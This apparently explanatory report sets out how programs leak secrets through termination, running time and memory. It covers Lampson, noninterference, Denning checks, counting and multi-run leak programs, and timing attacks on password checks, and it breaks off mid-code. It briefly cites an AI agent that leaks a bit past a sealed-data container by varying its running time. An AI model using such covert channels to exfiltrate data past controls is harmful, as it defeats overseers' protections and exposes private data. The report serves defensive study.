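# How code with no input or output can leak secrets through running time, termination and memory use

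## How can code that sends nothing reveal anything?

A program's running time, its memory use and whether it finishes can all depend on the data it processes, so someone who watches it run may learn about that data even if the program cannot write a file or send a message. Such leaks are a concern of information-flow security, the branch of computer science that deals with where data goes after a program has read it. Access controls, such as passwords and file permissions, determine which programs may read a file but don't limit what those programs do with the contents. For example, a program allowed to read the payroll can copy it into a public folder, and researchers have worked since the 1970s on ways to prevent that.

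Suppose a company hires an outside contractor to write a payroll function. The function receives one employee's salary and returns the take-home pay in a sealed container that only payroll staff can open. It has no access to the network, the disk or the screen. The salary is the secret, and the contractor, who wants to know it, is the observer. In this report, an observer is anyone who tries to learn a secret from what is visible when the code runs.

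*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a sealed container of this kind, called Classified, for AI agents that write code to process private data. Code without clearance works on the contents through an operation called map, which applies a function to them and seals the result. Printing the container gives a row of asterisks. The protection depends on map accepting only pure functions.

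### What purity leaves out

A pure computation returns a value and does nothing else that its language counts as an effect, such as writing a file or sending a message. Each language has its own list of effects. In *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026), Odersky and colleagues use an extension of the language Scala in which anything that grants access to the outside, such as a file handle or a network connection, is a capability. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function holds, and a pure type cannot capture any. If the contractor's function tries to hold on to a file handle, the compiler rejects it before it runs.

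A function needs no capability to loop a million times, fill a gigabyte of memory or run forever. Odersky and colleagues say they do not cover timing or termination, and they give the example of an agent that leaks one bit by spending more or less time inside map depending on the contents. They also let trusted library code keep a hidden cache of earlier results, on the ground that its effects are not observable. That is correct as far as the language is concerned, because the function returns the same values with or without the cache. But a cache is meant to make the second call faster than the first, and anyone who times the calls can observe the difference.

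None of this is specific to Scala. Programmers argued for years about what "pure" means, and Sabry (1998), in *What is a purely functional language?*, proposed a formal definition. Roughly, a functional language is pure if its programs give the same answers under three ways of passing an argument to a function: computing it before the call, recomputing it at every use, or computing it at the first use and remembering the result. The answers have to agree only "modulo divergence and errors", so the three versions may differ in whether they finish and whether they fail. Some such exception is necessary because if an argument takes forever to compute and the function never uses it, the first method hangs while the other two return a value. The methods can also differ greatly in speed, since the second repeats work that the third remembers, and a function can take any amount of time and still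 be pure in Sabry's sense.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described the payroll company's worry in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which considers a customer who runs a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote, on private data. Wrong answers would show the customer that the service had done its job badly, but there would generally be no sign if it passed the data to its owner. Lampson used the name "confinement" for running a program so that it can pass information only to its caller.

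Much of the note lists ways a service can leak data to its owner. The service can store the data and return it when its owner next calls. It can write a permanent file in the owner's directory, let the owner read a temporary file before it disappears, or send a message to a process that the owner controls. It can also encode data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy and even a tightly restricted format can carry a few bits or tens of bits. If the owner pays for the machine time, the amount of time used can also convey information.

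The last two examples, which Lampson credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, are subtler. Many systems stop one program from reading a file while another is writing it. A service that can only read files can still signal by opening and closing one in a pattern, because its owner's program can try to open the same file and find it busy or free. Lampson gives a short protocol that sends a stream of bits this way with three files, one for the data and two as clocks. In the other example, the service varies the load on the machine by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a program running at the same time detects the changes in performance. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that information theory provides encodings that get the message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

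Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds of channel:

- **Storage channels** are anything the system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read. Files belong here, and so do the locks on them.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service ought to have, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** are things nobody meant for communication at all, such as the effect on system load.

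"Covert channel" now often implies that the leak is deliberate, and "side channel" is the usual term for the same kind of leak when it is unintended. Chong's lecture slides, *Language-Based Security*, instead define a side channel as a covert channel that a passive adversary observes.

Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next and, under the strictest rule, total isolation, to call no other program. The contractor's function is pure, so it meets the first requirement, but it breaks the second even though its code calls nothing outside. Lampson counted as a call any transfer of control that the program causes, including ones the programmer never wrote. The operating system takes control when a program touches memory that is not currently loaded, and again when the program's turn on the processor ends. Pure functions cause these interruptions like any other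 code. Lampson thought total isolation impractical and instead allowed a confined program to call others if they are trusted or are themselves confined, so the customer has to trust the operating system.

Lampson proposed a further rule, called masking, for the bill and the system load. Under this rule, the caller determines everything that goes into the channel. Customers would set their own bills, much as they do with purchase orders, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor can refuse the job. In the payroll example, the company decides how long the function will appear to take, whatever the salary. The operating system then has to match that time, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson thought this was simple in concept but possibly inefficient. The less wasteful alternative was to accept some leakage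 and limit its rate.

### Noninterference

Lampson's list covered the routes he could think of, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defined the absence of a leak. It modelled a computer as a machine with users, commands, and an output function that gives what each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with a second if, for every sequence of commands, deleting the first group's commands and running the rest leaves what the second group sees unchanged. In the payroll case, deleting everything the payroll clerk typed should change nothing on the contractor's screen.

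For a single program the usual version compares two runs, an idea that Chong traces to work by Cohen in 1976. Run the payroll function on a salary of 60,000, then on 150,000, and keep everything public the same. If the observer sees any difference, the function leaks. It is noninterfering if no pair of salaries produces a difference. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, write the condition for a program C roughly as follows:

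for all starting states s₁ and s₂, if s₁ =ₗ s₂ then C(s₁) ≈ₗ C(s₂)

=ₗ means that the two states agree on all public data, and ≈ₗ means that the observer cannot tell the two behaviours apart. The subscript stands for "low", the literature's term for public data; secret data is "high". Nobody can establish the condition by watching one run, because it relates pairs of runs.

Whether the payroll function passes depends on what ≈ₗ compares. If it compares only the final values of public variables, the function passes trivially, because its one result is sealed. If it also compares running times, the function passes only if it takes the same time for every salary. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function covered all the information the system gives its users. They added that users can presumably get information in other ways, which they did not attempt to describe.

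Later researchers extended the definition to cover some of those other ways. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of computer-checked security proofs, describes a model that records what leaks while the program runs, such as the memory addresses it accesses or the resources it consumes. The security condition is still noninterference, but the observer now also sees this record, so the record must not depend on the secret.

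### How a compiler catches a leak through a branch

Suppose the contractor's function could also set a public variable, band. The crudest leak is a direct copy:

```
band := salary
```

An indirect one takes two lines:

```
band := 0
if salary > 100000 then band := 1
```

Anyone who reads `band` after this code runs knows which side of 100,000 the salary falls on, even though the code never copies the salary and the number 1 alone contains no information about pay. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning (1977) called this kind of leak an implicit flow and direct copying an explicit flow, and they designed a check that finds both during compilation.

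Every variable has a security class. With just two classes, information may go from low to high but not from high to low. For an assignment, the compiler checks whether the highest class on the right-hand side may flow into the variable on the left. The direct copy fails because salary is high and band is low. The line that sets band to 1 would pass by itself because constants are low. So for every conditional, the compiler also checks whether the highest class in the condition may flow into the lowest class of any variable that the branches assign. Here the condition uses salary, which is high, and the branch assigns band, which is low, so the program fails. If band were high too, which in the payroll case means keeping it in the sealed container, the same two lines would pass.

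Reading the whole program text helps the compiler catch this leak. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a monitor that only checks assignments as they happen will miss the leak when the program skips the branch. If the salary is 80,000, there is no assignment to check, but band is still 0, so anyone who reads it can infer that the salary is no more than 100,000. Checking the text also produces false alarms. Denning and Denning give a program that tests whether x is zero and, inside that branch, makes a forbidden assignment only if x is not zero. The assignment can never run, but the check rejects the program anyway. Deciding exactly which programs are secure would amount to solving the halting problem, so they chose a stricter test that a compiler can carry out.

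After the conditional, a check of this type again treats the program as if it had never read the salary. Sabelfeld and Myers justify this by arguing that the program reaches the next line whatever the secret was. That is true only if both branches finish, and the most common definition of noninterference avoids this problem by comparing only runs that finish.

Errors can also leak secrets, as Denning and Denning found in their own scheme. Their program repeatedly adds a secret number to a total and writes a counter to a public file after each addition. Every line satisfies the scheme's rules, but the program stops when the total grows too large for the machine to store. Dividing the largest number the machine can store by the last counter gives approximately the secret. If that largest number is 2,147,483,647 and the last counter is 35,791, the secret is about 60,000. Denning and Denning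 proposed disabling such error traps except where the programmer has declared what should happen, so that the compiler can check that too. Odersky and colleagues turn errors into ordinary values, which the program can then seal like any other result.

Neither remedy addresses running time. Denning and Denning excluded it from their check, along with power consumption, noise and electromagnetic radiation. Other researchers had already shown how to keep the running time of an *isolated* program from depending on confidential data, but they reported that closing such channels on machines with shared resources was difficult at best and might be impossible.

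### What the contractor might still see

Suppose the function passes all these checks and the pay comes back sealed. Much of the run may still be visible, to different people.

| What shows | Who is in a position to see it | How it could depend on the salary |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run finishes | Anyone waiting for the result or for whatever comes after it | The function loops forever on some salaries |
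| How long it takes | A caller with a clock, another program on the same machine, or an owner who pays for the machine time | Higher salaries need more steps |
| How much memory it uses | Programs that share the memory, especially when it runs out | The function builds a longer table for some salaries |
| Error or success | The caller, unless the system seals errors as well | A large salary overflows a total |

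Heat and power consumption can also reveal secrets, though fewer observers can measure them. Sabelfeld and Myers mention smart cards, which draw their electricity from the terminal they are inserted into, and that terminal may belong to the attacker. A program that is secure on an idealised computer that uses no power can therefore be insecure on the card. Their general point is that a system protects confidential information only relative to some model of what people can observe. For example, a contractor who gets a single invoice at the end of the year can observe much less than one whose own code calls the function and times each call.

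### Honest and hostile code

Suppose the contractor is honest and writes the tax calculation as a loop over the tax brackets, stopping at the one the salary falls in. Higher brackets need more passes through the loop, so the calculation takes slightly longer. Someone who times the call precisely enough can work out the bracket, although the contractor never intended to reveal it. A dishonest contractor could write a function that returns the same correct pay but pauses whenever the salary is an odd number. Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf, in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow*, note that timing and termination channels can break a program's guarantees "either intentionally or inadvertently". The two-run definition does not distinguish between these cases, so both functions fail it once the observer has a clock.

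The honest function's leak is easier to stop than the hostile one's. The honest function reveals only what its algorithm happens to expose, here the bracket and not the exact figure, and the difference in time may be too small to detect amid the noise of a busy machine. The contractor who wrote it will also help, and once told about the problem can make the loop visit every bracket for every salary. The hostile author chooses which fact to send and how large to make the signal, and can counter added noise with a longer pause or the sort of encoding Lampson had in mind. Advice on careful programming is no use against that author. The company has to control what an observer can see of the run from outside the function, without knowing which fact the author chose to send.

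## How much does it reveal whether a program finishes?

Denning and Denning's check stops the payroll function from copying the salary into a public variable, directly or through a branch, but it accepts a function that hangs on certain salaries. Most later checkers have the same gap, which their designers left deliberately. No program can decide, for every loop, whether it ends. To prevent these leaks, a checker would have to either prove that each loop finishes, which is hard, or reject every loop whose condition depends on a secret. The second option would exclude a lot of ordinary code, such as a function that goes through the tax brackets until it finds the right one for a salary.

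In 2008 Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, examined the definition that researchers had used to justify the gap. They call it the "batch-job" definition, because it treats a program as a job that starts with some data in memory, runs once and leaves a result. It is the usual two-run comparison, limited to runs that finish and to the public values they leave behind. The definition therefore accepts this program:

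```
if salary = 0 then loop forever
band := 0
```

Whenever the program finishes, `band` is 0, so the final public values never differ. An observer who waits to see whether it finishes still learns whether the salary is zero. But a run can only finish or hang, so it reveals at most one bit of information. Researchers repeated this argument informally for years. The 1999 paper on JFlow, the language that became the Jif checker for Java programs, applied it to programs that crash because they run out of memory.

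### A program that counts up to the secret

The one-bit argument assumes that the observer sees nothing until the end. Many programs print results or send messages while they run, and each output shows that the program has got that far. Askarov and colleagues start with a program that plainly leaks. With the salary as the secret, it looks like this:

```
for i = 0 to salary
    output i
```

A checker of the Denning type rejects it, because a loop controlled by secret data writes to a public channel. Their next program moves the secret out of the loop's limit:

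```
for i = 0 to max
    output i
    if i = salary then loop forever
```

If the salary is 60,000, this program prints the numbers from 0 to 60,000 and then prints nothing more, so an observer can read the salary from the last number. Jif accepts the program, as do FlowCaml, a similar checker for the Caml language, and the SPARK Examiner, a tool for high-integrity software written in a form of Ada. The rules allow printing inside the loop because the limit `max` is public. The condition on the last line is secret, but no rule forbids it because the branch it controls neither prints anything nor assigns to a public variable. Adding an endless loop to the end of the first program would make the two behave identically, but the checkers would still reject the first and accept this one.

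The contractor's payroll function is pure, so it cannot print. But the program that calls it can, and any output after the call shows that the function finished.

### What each output can teach

The batch-job definition does not work for programs like these. Under it, even a program that prints the salary and then loops forever would count as secure, because no run of that program ever finishes. Askarov and colleagues replaced it with a definition based on what the observer knows at each moment. They assume that the observer has the program text and the public inputs, draws every correct inference from them, and can tell when the program has hung. They made the last assumption because an observer who could never recognise a hang would have to wait forever.

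Write K(o) for the set of secrets that could have produced the observations o. Before the program does anything, K contains every possible secret. It can only shrink as outputs arrive, and when one value is left the observer knows the secret. Noninterference in its strict form says that K never shrinks at all. For every output v that can follow o:

K(o, v) = K(o)

The weaker form lets the observer learn from the fact that another output came, but nothing more from which output it was:

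K(o, v) = the union of K(o, v′) over every possible next output v′

The counting program satisfies the weaker condition. After it prints 4, the next output can only be 5, so an observer who knows that something more has been printed learns nothing by reading it. The program that prints the salary and then hangs does not satisfy the condition, because seeing 60,000 reveals the salary, while knowing only that the program printed some number doesn't rule out any salary.

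Askarov and colleagues kept the older name, termination-insensitive noninterference, for the weaker condition. Later papers often call it progress-insensitive noninterference, because the observer watches whether output keeps coming, and call the strict condition progress-sensitive noninterference. In their 2008 paper, Askarov and colleagues proved that a Denning-type checker, extended with a rule for output, guarantees the weaker condition. A program that passes the check can therefore leak secrets through its progress, but not through anything else the model counts as visible.

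The condition has a simple consequence for deterministic programs. Once the public inputs are fixed, all secrets produce the same sequence of outputs, and they differ only in where it stops. For a secret that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the counting program gives the observer these possibilities:

| What the observer has seen | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 0, then silence | 0 |
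| 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0, 1, then silence | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, then silence | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

### Why counting is the best such a program can do

The table can be drawn as a tree that forks wherever the program might continue or stop producing output. If the program doesn't have to meet a security condition, the number of branches can grow quickly. For example, a program that prints the secret's binary digits one at a time has two possible outputs at each step, so t outputs can distinguish 2^t secrets.

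The weaker condition keeps the tree from spreading like that, because at most one branch at each point can lead to another output. If two different outputs could come next, then by the definition both would leave the observer with the same set of possible secrets. But a deterministic program has only one next output for each secret, so the two sets can't share a member, which is a contradiction. The only other branch is silence, where the tree stops. Each observation therefore adds at most one endpoint, so a tree t observations deep has at most t + 1.

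An N-bit secret has 2^N possible values, and the observer needs a separate endpoint for each to be certain of learning the secret in one run. This requires t + 1 ≥ 2^N, so there must be at least 2^N − 1 observations, counting a final silence as one. The counting program needs one more than this minimum because its first output appears for every secret. No program that satisfies the condition can do better than a brute-force search, so none can reliably leak the secret in time polynomial in N.

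An observer who stops early can still guess. If all secrets are equally likely, the best strategy is to pick any value that fits the observations so far. Each of the at most t + 1 endpoints gives one guess, which is the true secret with probability 1/2^N, so the overall chance of being right is at most (t + 1)/2^N. Guessing without watching the program succeeds with probability 1/2^N, so watching adds at most t/2^N, or about one chance in 4,300 for a 32-bit secret and a million observations.

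### From milliseconds to longer than the age of the universe

Askarov and colleagues also measured how fast a program can leak a secret this way. They wrote the counting program in FlowCaml and had it store each number in shared memory to avoid the delay of printing. A second process checked that memory at intervals and treated the program as hung if the number hadn't changed since the last check. On a 3 GHz machine, this recovered a 32-bit secret in under 6 seconds, or roughly 700 million values a second. In this case, the fastest they found, the secret fit into a single machine word and so took very little time to compare.

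Every extra bit doubles the time. A credit card number typically has 15 significant digits, or about 50 bits. That is 18 bits more than 32, so the search takes 2^18, or about 262,000, times as long. Askarov and colleagues put it at roughly 18½ days, and they consider encryption keys of 128 bits or more out of reach. Scaling from 6 seconds gives the following:

| Size of the secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
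|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | 6 seconds |
| 50 bits | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 18 days |
| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 800 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.5 × 10^22 years |

Faster hardware makes little difference at the bottom of the table, since a machine ten times as fast gains only about three bits. But most personal data belongs at the top of the table. A salary below a million fits into 20 bits, and ages, diagnoses and votes need even fewer. The theorems describe what happens as secrets grow, so they give no guarantee for secrets of a small, fixed size. They also concern learning the whole secret, whereas a contractor who only wants to know which of eight tax brackets someone is in needs at most seven observations, however many digits the salary has.

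The guessing bound also holds only if all values are equally likely, which is true of random keys but not of passwords that people choose. When some values are likelier than others, a hostile program can try the likeliest first, and the observer's chance of success can be as high as the combined probability of the t + 1 most likely values. For example, ten thousand observations are enough to find a password that takes up 128 bits in memory if it is one of the ten thousand most common.

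A crash can also stop the output, as in Denning and Denning's example of the overflowing total. Askarov and colleagues replaced the loop in their FlowCaml program with a function that calls itself until the machine runs out of space for unfinished calls. This stack overflow crashes the program at the same point in the count, so the last number output again equals the secret. They took this as evidence that termination leaks are not just extreme timing leaks, because a crash can stop a program's output without making the program run for a long time.

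### Running the program again

All of these bounds are for one run. In *Multi-run security* (2011), Birgisson and Sabelfeld studied observers who can rerun a program with a different public input. They describe a website where analysts, who may be hostile, send queries of their choice to a database of secret medical records. To isolate the effect of repetition, they used batch-job programs that print nothing along the way, for which the one-bit limit does hold in any single run.

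In their examples, h is the secret and l is the input that the observer picks. One program loops forever if h is anything other than zero. Running it a thousand times gives the same answer a thousand times, so the total leak is still one bit. Another loops forever if h equals l, which lets the observer test one guess per run until the program hangs. The third is the most damaging:

```
while h && l do skip
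```

Here `&&` compares the two numbers bit by bit, and the loop runs forever if they both have a 1 in the same place. The observer sets a single bit of l to 1 in each run and learns one bit of h, so a secret of N bits takes N runs instead of about 2^N observations. Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried this kind of leak in a program that Jif had certified, and it revealed one bit per second on a modest desktop computer. At that rate, a card number that would take 18 days to leak by counting in a single run would take less than a minute.

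Restarting a program is often easy. Anyone can send a web server another request, and a script in a browser can try again after a hang. A smart card may accept many inputs from the same terminal.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld restored the one-bit limit with a rule about loops. Each variable has two labels, one for whether it is secret and one for whether the observer controls it. A loop's condition may depend on secret data or on the observer's data, but not both, and the same applies to any branch containing the loop. The rule accepts the first program and rejects the other two. They proved that in any program that follows the rule, either the observer never learns anything new about the secret by changing the public input, or the secret makes no difference to what the observer sees. The total leak over any number of runs is therefore at most one bit.

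The proof assumes that the secret stays the same from run to run, so a function that the company calls for 500 employees could leak a bit about each of them. It also assumes that the program text is fixed and trusted, and that the observer can choose only the inputs. A hostile author who can keep submitting new programs could put a different test in each one and collect a bit every time. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to programs that produce output as they run, because any public output after a loop on secret data reveals something before the run ends.

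Threads, parts of a program that run side by side, can leak in one run what otherwise takes many runs. Birgisson and Sabelfeld describe a program with one thread for each bit of the secret. Each thread hangs if its bit is 1 and otherwise prints its own number, so the missing numbers reveal the whole secret. The exponential bound of 2008 doesn't help because it covers a single sequence of outputs, and one hung thread doesn't stop the others. Moore, Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security*, likewise note that the leak grows in proportion to the number of processes. Birgisson and Sabelfeld expect their rule to catch the threaded program if the checker treats each thread's number as data under the observer's control, but they did not prove it.

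### What it costs to forbid the leak

Progress-sensitive noninterference rules out all these programs, including the ones that leak a single bit. It also prevents leaks from adding up over repeated runs, because no single run reveals anything. But it is hard to enforce. Early checkers rejected every loop with a secret condition. Later ones allowed such loops but rejected any public output or assignment after them, so a program that looped on a secret salary could not print even a page number afterwards.

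Much of what these checkers reject is harmless. Moore and colleagues give this example, in which `stride` is public:

```
output 0
while secret > 0 do
    secret := secret - stride
output 1
```

If `stride` is positive, the loop always ends and the final output reveals nothing. If it is zero or negative, the loop ends only when the secret was already zero or less, and the output reveals this. A checker that analyzes the program before it runs may not have the value of `stride`.

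Moore and colleagues let the program pause before a loop that might not end and consult a "termination oracle", a tool that tries to prove whether the loop ends, using only public data. If the oracle can prove that the loop ends for every possible secret, or that it hangs for every possible secret, the program continues. Otherwise the program stops there. Stopping reveals nothing, because the oracle's result doesn't depend on the secret. Their prototype took under 0.8 seconds to handle a simple pair of nested loops, and they point out that a compiler could do this work in advance for loops like these, which always end. The system can also permit a fixed number B of outputs after loops that the oracle can't settle, which limits the leak to log₂(B + 1) bits.

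To find out how many real loops would need such proofs, they modified the Jif compiler and ran it on Civitas, a remote voting system written in Jif, and on Jif's own standard library. They then examined the flagged loops by hand.

| | Loops | Loops that needed a termination proof | Provable by simple arithmetic | Provable by reasoning about data structures | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitas | 310 | 89 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
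| Jif standard library | 75 | 66 | 28 | 35 | 3 |

Nearly all the flagged loops in Civitas counted towards a fixed limit in constant steps, and existing tools can easily prove that such loops end. The three bugs in the library were loops that didn't move on to the next item. One was in a method that checks whether one collection contains everything in another, and the loop finished only if the second collection was empty. A program that called this method on secret data could have leaked information about that data without the programmer knowing. Every other loop examined always ends.

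The audit is good evidence that careful programmers could work with the strict property if their compiler came with a termination prover. But it covered only two bodies of code, both written by people already using a security checker, and looked only for leaks within a single method. The library also needed the harder kind of proof for about half of its flagged loops, though Moore and colleagues note that someone has to do that work only once.

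Moore and colleagues describe a compromise, a system by Demange and Sands that applies the strict property to small secrets and the weaker one to big secrets, which would take too long to leak by counting. This is reasonable for a program that runs once in a single thread. With multiple threads or repeated runs, as in the bit-by-bit example, big secrets lose that protection.

### Mixing trusted and untrusted code

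*Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (Bay and Askarov, 2020) describes a consensus that the weaker property suits trusted code, where the aim is to catch accidents, while untrusted code needs progress-sensitive or timing-sensitive noninterference. An honest programmer has no reason to write a loop that counts up to a salary and hangs, but a hostile one can do so in a few lines, and the standard checkers will certify it.

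Many programs contain both kinds of code. Bay and Askarov give the example of a news widget on a web page. A third party supplies the widget, which downloads the latest news and shows the user's favourite topic. The topic must not reach the news server. To save traffic, the widget keeps a secret counter and contacts the server only on every tenth call. Because the server may never answer, whether the widget finishes can depend on the counter. The strict property rejects this legitimate widget, while the weaker one would accept a widget that is written to hang when the topic is politics.

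They treat the leak as a declassification, a deliberate and permitted release of secret information. Their language enforces the strict property everywhere except inside marked blocks, called tini blocks after the initials of the weaker property. When a block ends, the program makes that fact public. To do so, it needs an authority, a permit that specifies which level of secrets the release may draw on. The host page can issue an authority that allows the program to reveal termination but not any values.

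In the news example, the authority covers the widget's counter but not the user's topic, so the widget is allowed to reveal, by finishing, something about whether it had to contact the server. If it instead runs a loop that depends on the topic, the monitor supervising the run does not let it pass the end of the block, and an observer sees nothing more whether or not the loop ended. In general, Bay and Askarov's security condition requires that an observer learn nothing new from an ordinary event. The observer may learn from the end of a tini block only that the program got there, and this must reveal no more than someone with access to the authority's level of secrets could already have worked out.

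Jif and the operating system HiStar already had commands for releasing information about control flow, but no theorem established how much those commands could leak. Bay and Askarov proved that their monitor enforces the new condition. They also built it into the research language Troupe, where a case study of about 500 lines needed nine blocks. The monitor is crude, and rejects even a program that branches on a secret, does nothing in either branch and then sets a public variable. A block also releases as much as its authority allows, so if the host gives a hostile widget too much authority, the widget can use all of it. Bay and Askarov leave it to programmers to avoid that mistake.

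### Who may influence the leak

An authority limits which secrets can leak, but not who decides what leaks. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) adds that restriction. Its example is a phone app that draws nearby attractions on a map. The phone's system code finds the user's exact location, which is secret, and the region, which the app may send to its server. Code supplied by the app's maker then draws the map using both.

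The app can hang in several places. The location lookup may hang where the signal is poor, which unintentionally reveals a little about where the user is. The app's server may stop responding, which reveals nothing about the user. Or the drawing code may be written to hang when the user is at a certain address. A developer might reasonably accept the first two and forbid the third. The app won't compile under the strict property, while the weaker property permits all three hangs.

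Cecchetti first defines a property, leakage-free progress, that captures the difference between progress-insensitive and progress-sensitive noninterference. A program has leakage-free progress if the public events so far always determine whether another will follow. This is a weak guarantee on its own, since a program that prints the secret and then stops satisfies it. A program satisfies progress-sensitive noninterference exactly when it satisfies both progress-insensitive noninterference and leakage-free progress, so a designer can relax the rule about progress without changing the rest of the protection.

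The relaxed rule is called nonmalleable progress leakage. Its main part compares four runs, which combine two secrets with two versions of whatever the attacker controls. If the observer can't tell the two secrets apart with the first version, switching to the second must not make one secret's run continue where the other's stops. The rule allows leaks through progress, but the attacker must not be able to create them. A mirror-image condition keeps secrets from affecting how much control the attacker has over progress.

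A compiler can enforce this by labeling each piece of code with the secrecy of the information that determines whether it finishes, and with who could have influenced that outcome. The program may make the outcome public only if everyone who could have influenced it was also allowed to read the information. In the map app, the location lookup passes because the attacker has no influence over the signal. Drawing code that loops on the exact location fails because the app's maker wrote it and isn't allowed to know the location. A loop over the list of attractions passes because the list is public.

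Cecchetti gives an algorithm that inserts the releases, so programmers don't have to mark them themselves. It goes through the program twice and finds a permissible arrangement whenever there is one. Removing any release it inserts, with no other change, would make the program fail the check, so a reviewer gets a short list of the places where progress can leak.

Cecchetti checked all the theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They rely on one added assumption: a loop that never gets stuck either ends, reaches an iteration that never ends, or repeats forever. This is obvious in ordinary mathematics, but it doesn't follow from Rocq's stricter logic alone, because a proof would have to determine which of the three applies, and that would mean solving the halting problem. Cecchetti derived the statement from classical logic in Rocq and then used it as an axiom.

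The proofs cover a small language with numbers, assignments, branches and loops, but no command for releasing ordinary data. The results have not yet been extended to practical languages. The rules also include no way to prove that loops end. If the payroll company adopted them, the honest contractor's loop that stops at the right tax bracket would therefore face the same restriction as a hostile one. Nothing public could follow the loop, because its condition depends on the salary and the contractor who wrote it isn't allowed to read the salary. A loop that goes through every bracket for every salary would pass, because its condition is public.

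## How does running time reveal a secret?

A payroll function that goes through every tax bracket for every salary always finishes, so it passes even the strict rules on progress. But it can take longer for some salaries than others, for example if it does extra arithmetic in each bracket the salary reaches. Running time can reveal more than whether the run finishes, because it can have many different values. If the contractor can tell 1,024 running times apart, a single call can reveal up to ten bits, enough to narrow a salary below one million to a range of about 1,000.

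### Where the differences come from

Programmers and chip designers make programs faster by skipping work that a particular input doesn't need, and the time saved then depends on the input. The simplest case is a branch with more work on one side:

```
if salary > 100000 then tax := tax + surcharge
```

Only high salaries need the addition, so the running time reveals which side of 100,000 the salary falls on. If a program runs such a branch many times, its total running time reveals how often it took the longer side. Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, gives the example of DES, an encryption standard with a 56-bit key. Some DES software does slightly more work for each 1 in the key, so its running time can reveal how many 1s there are, which gives an attacker just under four bits of information about the key on average.

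A loop can reveal a secret if the number of passes it makes depends on that secret. If a function makes one pass for every thousand in a salary, it makes 60 passes for 60,000 and 150 for 150,000. Someone who times the function and knows how long each pass takes can work out the salary to within a thousand.

Comparisons often leak because they stop early. A typical password check compares the attempt with the real password one letter at a time and returns "no" at the first mismatch. An attempt with the right first letter therefore takes slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong first letter. Suppose the password has eight lowercase letters. Without timing, an observer may have to try all 26⁸ possibilities, or about 209 billion. With timing, the observer can try up to 26 first letters, keep the one that took longest, and repeat this for each remaining letter. The whole password then takes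 at most 26 × 8 = 208 attempts. Even if the observer has to time each attempt 1,000 times to detect the difference reliably, that is 208,000 timings, about a millionth of the work. A ninth letter would multiply the number of possibilities by 26 but add at most 26 attempts for an observer who uses timing.

Memory caches can cause leaks even in code whose branches and loops don't depend on a secret. A cache is a small, fast store where the processor keeps copies of recently used data. If the payroll function looks up the tax rate in a table with one entry per bracket, the lookup is faster when the part of the table it needs is already in the cache. The time can therefore reveal whether this salary uses the same part of the table as an earlier one. Kocher warned that several ciphers could leak this way unless they used their tables identically in every encryption.

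Some single instructions also vary in speed, such as division, which on many processors takes longer for some numbers than for others. KyberSlash is a recent leak of this kind. It arose because software for Kyber, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, divided a secret number. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing software for timing leaks, puts the expected difference at about 20 clock cycles, or roughly 7 nanoseconds on a 3 GHz processor.

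### Adding time to the definition

Timing-sensitive noninterference extends the two-run comparison to cover all these cases. Write T(s) for everything the observer sees when the program starts in state s, with the time of each event:

T(s) = (v₁, t₁), (v₂, t₂), …

The program is secure if T(s₁) = T(s₂) for all starting states s₁ and s₂ that agree on public data. The times may still depend on public data, such as the number of employees. The definition also rules out leaks through progress, because an output that arrives in one run but never in the other makes the lists T(s₁) and T(s₂) different.

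Whether a program leaks secrets through its running time can depend on what t measures. Researchers proving theorems about programming languages usually count steps, but a program can take the same number of steps for every secret while its cache lookups take different amounts of time. Barthe calls a program "constant-resource" if its use of time or any other resource doesn't depend on secrets. Researchers have used proof-checking software to verify type systems that enforce this property. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026), a logic for proving programs secure, also covers timing leaks.

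### Observers without a clock

So far the observer has had a clock, and researchers call this external timing. In a program with several threads, the order in which the threads finish can take the place of a clock, which is known as internal timing. Suppose two threads share the public variable `band`:

```
Thread A:  if salary > 100000 then do a long calculation
           band := 1

Thread B:  do a medium calculation
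           band := 0
```

If the salary is 80,000, thread A skips its calculation and sets `band` to 1, and thread B later changes it to 0. If the salary is 150,000, thread A runs the calculation, so thread B finishes first and `band` ends up as 1. Anyone who reads `band` afterwards can tell whether the salary is above or below 100,000 without timing anything. A Denning-style check accepts each thread on its own because neither assigns to `band` inside a branch that depends on the salary.

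Removing clocks from the language doesn't stop timing leaks in programs with threads, because a thread that keeps adding one to a shared counter can serve as a clock. Making thread A take the same time for every salary stops the leak in the example, as long as the system doesn't use secrets to decide which thread runs next.

### From one machine to a campus network

Kocher showed that small differences in time could reveal an entire encryption key. His target was a calculation at the heart of the RSA and Diffie–Hellman systems, which raises a known number y to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after division by n. A simple program for it goes through the bits of x:

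```
s := 1
for each bit of x
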